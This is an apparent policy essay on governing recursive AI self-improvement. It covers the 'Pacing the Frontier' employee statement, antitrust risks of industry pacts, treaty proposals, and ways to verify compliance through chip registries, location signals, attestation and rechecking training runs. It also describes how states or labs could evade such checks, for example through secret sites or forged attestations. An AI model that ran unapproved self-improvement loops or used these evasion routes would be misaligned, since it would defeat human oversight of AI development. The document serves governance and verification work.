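The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of competing AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The statement warns that automated research could accelerate AI development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" once AI does much of the research.

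Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the statement does not call for any company to slow down now. The statement also does not propose a licence, a threshold, a penalty or a date. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Dean Ball also signed, though he had opposed mandatory safety standards in February. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being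 Able to Pace the Frontier* that Elon Musk's AI company was missing.

Mowshowitz also reproduces a rough count from the first evening, when the list included about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or about 4% across the three, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories were too few, and too weighted towards senior people, to show what most employees think. A copy of the list from that day, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 withheld their names. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories.

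The statement is better evidence about the dilemma. People who know their companies' plans said publicly that competition prevented them from slowing down alone, and chief scientists had little to gain personally by exaggerating this. Their employers may have gained something, since asking for future tools requires nothing of them today. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

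Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, criticised the statement for understating the danger. He said that calls for "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem look solvable by ordinary means. Mowshowitz replied that the statement was deliberately vague so that people with different views of the risk could support the same preparations. The signatories might therefore disagree as soon as anyone proposed an actual slowdown.

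An older proposal for stopping together, *Coordinated Pausing*, dates from the time of GPT-4. It would have developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause and the others would pause related work. The paper cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities, so disagreement over the principle was evidently not the obstacle.

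### The antitrust problem

Five state legislators who had sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI wanted the companies to go further than the employees had asked. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September, they called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with terms the laboratories would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. They asked for this because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, not as a replacement for regulation.

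American antitrust law makes such a framework risky. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to produce less or improve their products more slowly, and a good motive doesn't make such an agreement legal. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI.

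According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition. The plaintiffs want to represent paying users across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to *Pacing the Frontier*.

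That part of the case looks weak, because American courts generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government, and the July statement was a petition. The September exchange is easier to challenge, but the plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and four executives can praise the same idea in public without agreeing to do anything. Both sides can use Altman's reply, because he welcomed a federal framework but also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting.

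The plaintiffs in the suit do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine its safety, which implies that the government should set the pace.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question about this in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought an exemption was unnecessary, though many would welcome guidance. For instance, a company could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a letter stating whether the department would challenge it. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

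In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled on antitrust grounds against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. Under that reasoning, an agreement among AI companies to share information about dangerous incidents would probably be legal, since it does not restrict what anyone sells, but an agreement to delay every new model by three months might not be.

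A legislature can still impose the delay itself, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with one another. The antitrust problem is therefore a reason to prefer binding rules over an industry pact. One of the Chamber's respondents reached the same conclusion, calling for regulation in advance because the developers' incentives would not protect the public.

### A government opposed to both routes

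The Trump administration has resisted both an industry agreement and a law. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called the exemption request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, but Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

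President Trump also rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", Fortune reports. At the end of the month he signed the voluntary accord with six AI companies, whose terms Basu summed up as an instruction to "press ahead". He then turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), despite progress at a summit with President Xi. The refusal was not complete, because the White House had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

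An official can reasonably distrust a private pact between the market leaders and also worry that regulation will help China. But together, these positions leave companies in the upper-left cell of the payoff table with no way to stay there. The administration has shown that it can restrict models when it wants to, as it did in June, but it has not offered rules that would assure a careful company that its rivals were being equally careful.

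### Do strict rules protect the companies that ask for them?

The suspicion behind "moat-digging" is widespread, including among many who do not share the administration's dislike of regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf notes that when Amodei proposed slowing down, Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. The July letter defending open models warned that a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology with a few providers. Its signatories included companies that would profit from open models, but that does not make the warning wrong.

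A company can have a selfish motive for supporting a good rule, so it is better to judge the rule by its effect on newcomers. Fixed costs hurt small firms most, as the figures for quality-management systems show. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small firms much of this burden. ControlAI's proposed compute licence would not, because even a fairly small data centre would need one.

Rules on self-improvement can preserve a leading company's advantage or reduce it. California's proposed cap would limit each of the largest companies to the same share of its own computing, so a leader with five times as many chips as a rival would keep its fivefold advantage. Amodei's proposed waiting period could reduce the lead, because it would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones. The leader would have to wait while a challenger with an older model carried on, so a company that wanted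 only to protect its position would be unwise to propose it.

The leader might still gain if the rules made customers trust its products more. A hospital can't test a diagnostic model thoroughly on its own, so official clearance makes the model easier to buy.

Amodei makes a broader version of this argument, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. His evidence is his own experience as a chief executive with a company to promote, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce.

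Investors did not punish Anthropic for its first steps. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, when it announced the 14-day wait and the training delay. One morning's trading proves little, especially as the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Investors may also have noticed that the delay would cost Anthropic little. A 90-day wait that applied to Anthropic but not to its rivals would be a much harder test.

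## International agreement and how compliance could be checked

A national regime for self-improving AI has two gaps that hiring more inspectors would not close. It has little power over a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the country, and governments tend to exempt their own work. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a strict regime copied that exemption, an intelligence agency could run a self-improvement loop that the law forbids companies to run. Other governments could not inspect the project, and many would assume it was dangerous.

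### What an agreement would have to specify

Negotiators would have to settle what the agreement forbids, whom it covers, who inspects and what follows a breach.

A foreign inspector would find it hard to observe the activity that matters most, which is an AI system selecting and adopting changes to models without a person's decision. Negotiators might therefore limit something countable instead. Arms-control treaties have often limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites can count only the launchers. An AI agreement could adopt the two limits proposed in California, a cap on computing power for self-improvement and a waiting period before a new model helps to train others. Either limit would restrict some harmless work and allow some dangerous work, but the parties could at least tell whether it had been broken.

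The agreement would have to cover military and state laboratories as well as companies. Otherwise a government could move a company's researchers and chips onto a military base and continue the work there. Armies would not want foreign inspectors near computers that hold their war plans, so a workable agreement might confine automated research to separate, declared sites and open only those to inspection.

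Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. Otherwise, a state could comply with the agreement at its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

The response to a breach has to be fast. If each round takes five hours, a loop would complete 144 rounds while a council spent 30 days debating an inspector's report. The agreement could require the site to stop as soon as inspectors report a suspected breach, and leave the debate until afterwards. It should also settle what happens to the models the loop produced, because a state that is allowed to keep them could benefit from a breach even after admitting it.

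### What governments have signed so far

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing of models before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

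According to the Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries were at the launch. They included the heads of government of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. Nobody signed for the United States or China, where the leading developers are.

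The Call does not mention self-improvement. Testing before deployment would miss models that companies use only internally, and a promise to explore an institution does not oblige anyone to create one. The signatories still have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies the optics for those machines. Countries without a frontier laboratory can also close their markets. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), by the head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urges every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

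In November, a smaller group of nine governments and nine companies signed the more detailed *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Britain, France and Japan joined this time, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The developers among them promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Most AI laws do not cover those stages. But the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help, and the declaration sets no penalty for breaking a promise. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

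### What campaigners and the UN rights chief want

CeSIA helps run a more ambitious campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with an independent body to verify compliance. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, as has the Chinese developer Z.ai. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that no such agreement existed four months before the deadline. The Paris Declaration did not contain one either.

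The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines, but one of its examples would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This would ban a capability, which is much broader than banning an activity. GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model from a short prompt, so someone could argue that it is capable of improving itself, even if OpenAI never uses it to do so. The exception for authorisation is too permissive, because an engineer could authorise a self-improvement loop once and let it run for a year.

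The *Statement on RSI 2026*, dated 24 September 2026, from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, calls on governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. It asks them to turn the limits that companies now set and judge for themselves into one common threshold that outsiders verify, and to open negotiations at once on thresholds and on an authority able to check them. It is the most practical of the short texts because it starts from limits that companies have already accepted. But OpenAI's limit concerns a model's ability, while Anthropic's concerns the acceleration of its research, so negotiators would first have to choose what to measure.

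Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took a similar position in an open letter on 14 September. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he wants states hosting frontier companies to require incident reports and verify what AI systems can do. He also asked the United States and China to align their rules so companies could not gain by moving to the laxer country. According to Brakel, Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, though his office can't compel anyone to do so.

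The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone furthest by drafting a whole treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (two ordinary servers' worth) would have to put it under monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they let developers do more with the same number of operations.

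The draft shows how restrictive a treaty would have to be to prevent superintelligence rather than manage it. Its limit on training is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so no company could train another model at the present scale. Many universities would have to register their computers. The restriction on research, which bears most directly on self-improvement, is the hardest to check because a better training method may fit in a few pages of text.

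### What inspectors could see

Several of these proposals depend on being able to check whether states are complying. Computing hardware is the most useful thing to monitor, because advanced AI chips are expensive, come from very few factories and use a lot of electricity.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips, and where | Could start from sales records; no worldwide registry exists |
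| Satellite pictures, heat and electricity data | Where the large data centres are and roughly how big | In use |
| Visits to data centres | The number of chips, how they are connected, what the logs contain | Possible now, if the state agrees |
| Timed signals | Whether a chip is near where its owner says | Early products |
| Reports signed by the chip | Which software is running | On sale, but not secure against the chip's owner |
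| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether the declared training produced the declared model | Research |
| Analysis of power use and network traffic | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Research |
| Sealed devices that enforce limits | That a chip cannot exceed its permitted use | Research designs |

**A chip registry** would work much like a vehicle registry: each chip would have a serial number, the factory would report its sale, and the owner would report every transfer. The registry would be reliable for new chips but much less so for the millions already sold. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China also makes AI chips, so the registry would need records from its factories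 too.

Timed signals could help find chips that have moved. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays elsewhere in the network can make the chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A treaty would have to make such software compulsory and treat any chip that stopped answering as missing.

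Electricity use reveals large sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that including its share of the server, network and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes. It also needs substations, cooling equipment and months of building work, all of which a satellite can photograph. A site with 100 chips needs 140 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets use.

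Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, but they also need to know what the chips are doing. Some chips can already sign a report about the software they are running. This works well when a customer wants to check a distant cloud provider. It is less reliable between rival states, because a state that wants to cheat has physical access to the chip. In October 2025 *TEE.fail* showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the secret keys that server processors use to sign such reports, which would let anyone holding the keys sign false ones.

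Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking the training itself. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep the data, code and intermediate versions from each declared run. An inspector could then rerun parts of the training and compare the results. If a run has 1,000 stages and the developer has faked 300 of them, an inspector who reruns ten stages at random will catch at least one fake about 97% of the time, using a hundredth of the original computation. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

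The snapshots can also reveal runs that the developer hasn't declared. If undeclared work takes up 1% of a data centre's chip time, 300 random snapshots have a 95% chance of catching some of it. If it takes up only 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 for the same chance.

An inspector who reruns a company's training sees the company's most valuable secrets. A sealed computer could do the comparison instead and report only whether the results matched, but both states would have to trust it. Establishing that trust is one of the main unsolved problems in the field, because rival states would suspect each other of tampering with the computer's chips or software.

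### Why self-improvement is harder to see than a large training run

A large training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks and produces one set of weights. In automated research, AI agents write code and run many small experiments, and this work can stop, start and move between buildings. An outside observer can't distinguish agents writing training code from agents writing code for a bank.

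Research on self-learning AI can also use very little electricity and few chips. Epoch AI's research test takes 3,000 chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would use 4,200 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an American home uses in five months. A cluster of 15 H100s, just below the size covered by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty, could run the test in a little over eight days. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run eight such tests a day on 1% of its capacity.

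The main difficulty is that the law distinguishes between loops by who decides. Two laboratories could run the same experiments on the same chips and differ only in that at one of them a researcher reads the results and chooses what to adopt. Even better sensors for power use or network traffic would not detect that difference. Inspectors would need approval records, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. A determined government can control all of these far more easily than it can hide a power station.

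Hardware checks are still useful, because a loop that finds better methods needs many chips to turn them into a powerful model. A secret site with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and used at 40% of capacity, would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. That leaves time for someone to notice. But if the loop's discoveries halved the computing needed three times, the run would take about 36 days, so other countries would get less warning as the secret research became more successful.

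Making each state account for its chips may therefore be more practical than searching for forbidden loops. Owners of large data centres would show that their chip time went to customers, declared training or supervised research, and any unexplained use would be grounds for an inspection. The tamper-resistant gateway that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes for automated research could produce the records for the supervised research. Small secret sites would remain a risk, but they would have to work without the country's main supply of chips.

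### How far nuclear safeguards are a model

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The comparison is helpful in some ways but misleading in others.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
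| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | No agreed amount, and it falls as methods improve |
| Can it be copied? | No | Chips cannot; weights and methods can |
| Time to detect a breach | The IAEA aims for one month for the most dangerous material | A loop could finish 144 five-hour rounds in a month |
| Physical traces | Radiation and tiny particles found only in nuclear work | Heat, electricity and traffic like those of any data centre |
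| Who accepts full inspection | States without nuclear weapons | The leading states would have to |
| What inspectors must see | Material, and not the design of a bomb | Possibly code, weights and research plans |

The comparison with nuclear safeguards works best for chips, which, like enriched uranium, are scarce. Making either one requires rare equipment, so inspectors can start with a few suppliers and track the product from there. The IAEA's routine methods, such as checking a state's records against its physical stock and sealing items that should not be moved, would suit chips quite well.

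The comparison with nuclear arms control fails because an AI model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A country that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have kept a copy on a portable drive. Inspectors could check that the country had too few chips to run the model on a large scale, but they could never certify that the model was gone.

Inspecting the leading countries is a bigger problem. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and the rest accepted inspection. A similar AI agreement would exempt the two countries whose laboratories are closest to self-improving AI. Better precedents are the agreements in which Washington and Moscow limited their own missiles and inspected each other's bases. Those took years to negotiate, even though each side had a fairly good idea of what the other possessed.

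Nuclear controls have also failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors discovered its size only after the 1991 Gulf War. States then agreed on broader powers for inspectors to visit undeclared sites, but these apply only in countries that accept them. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. An AI agreement that also let states leave after a notice period would achieve little if a state could do most of the forbidden work during that period.

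Biology may be the closer comparison, because the work is small in scale, has peaceful uses and is easy to hide in an ordinary laboratory. The red-lines campaign cites the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate. But that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing. The campaign also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a stronger example because it has an inspectorate that has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That figure covers only what states declared, however, and investigators found that Syria used sarin after it had joined the treaty and declared its stocks.

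### Is there any point in building verification before a deal?

No agreement that includes both the United States and China is in sight. Aguirre reports that President Trump, speaking at the UN in September, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, in the trade publication Capacity, describes the US government as opposed to multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage. Tanner and colleagues saw the divide between the two countries widen over the summer, even as the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva for its first dialogue on AI governance. The day after Trump spoke, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, though their companies can't sign treaties themselves.

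A sceptic can add that verification wouldn't remove this obstacle, because even perfect sensors would not persuade a government that wants to stay ahead to accept a limit. Trump did not say that he would accept an agreement if it could be verified. The verification research could also arrive too late.

Supporters of building verification tools first argue that a government can't seriously consider a limit that its rival could secretly ignore. The states face a prisoner's dilemma. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification now so that a later deal between the United States and China is possible. In June 2026, Anthropic argued for a slowdown that the participants could verify. This depends on the same tools, because without them a careful company or country would be relying on its rivals' word.

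A slowdown is also easier to check than a complete ban. For example, a rule might require developers to wait 60 days before using a new model in research. When training ends, the developer gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about how the model works. If a random check of the research computers on day 20 finds a model with that fingerprint, or one whose fingerprint was never registered, the developer has broken the rule. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether the work amounted to recursive self-improvement. The check still relies on an accurate reading of the chips' memory, which researchers have not yet made secure against a hostile owner.

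The supporters' best argument is historical. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made a nuclear test ban politically possible, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed one only ten months later. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The governments could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the treaty left out underground tests, which continued for decades.

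The sceptics are probably right that verification will not produce an agreement by itself. But an accident worse than the Hugging Face breach could persuade the US and Chinese governments to seek one within weeks, which would leave no time to design, test and install new hardware. They would have to rely on verification methods that already worked. At present, those methods would let them limit large training runs at known data centres, but automated research on a few hundred chips would stay outside the agreement, as underground nuclear tests stayed outside the 1963 test ban.

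Much of the investment would also be useful without a treaty. A chip registry would help the United States enforce its export controls, and secure reports from hardware would let a national inspector verify a company's records. The countries that signed the Call could begin with their own data centres. They host only a small part of the world's AI computing, but two of them could inspect each other's sites and learn which methods still work against a serious attempt to cheat.
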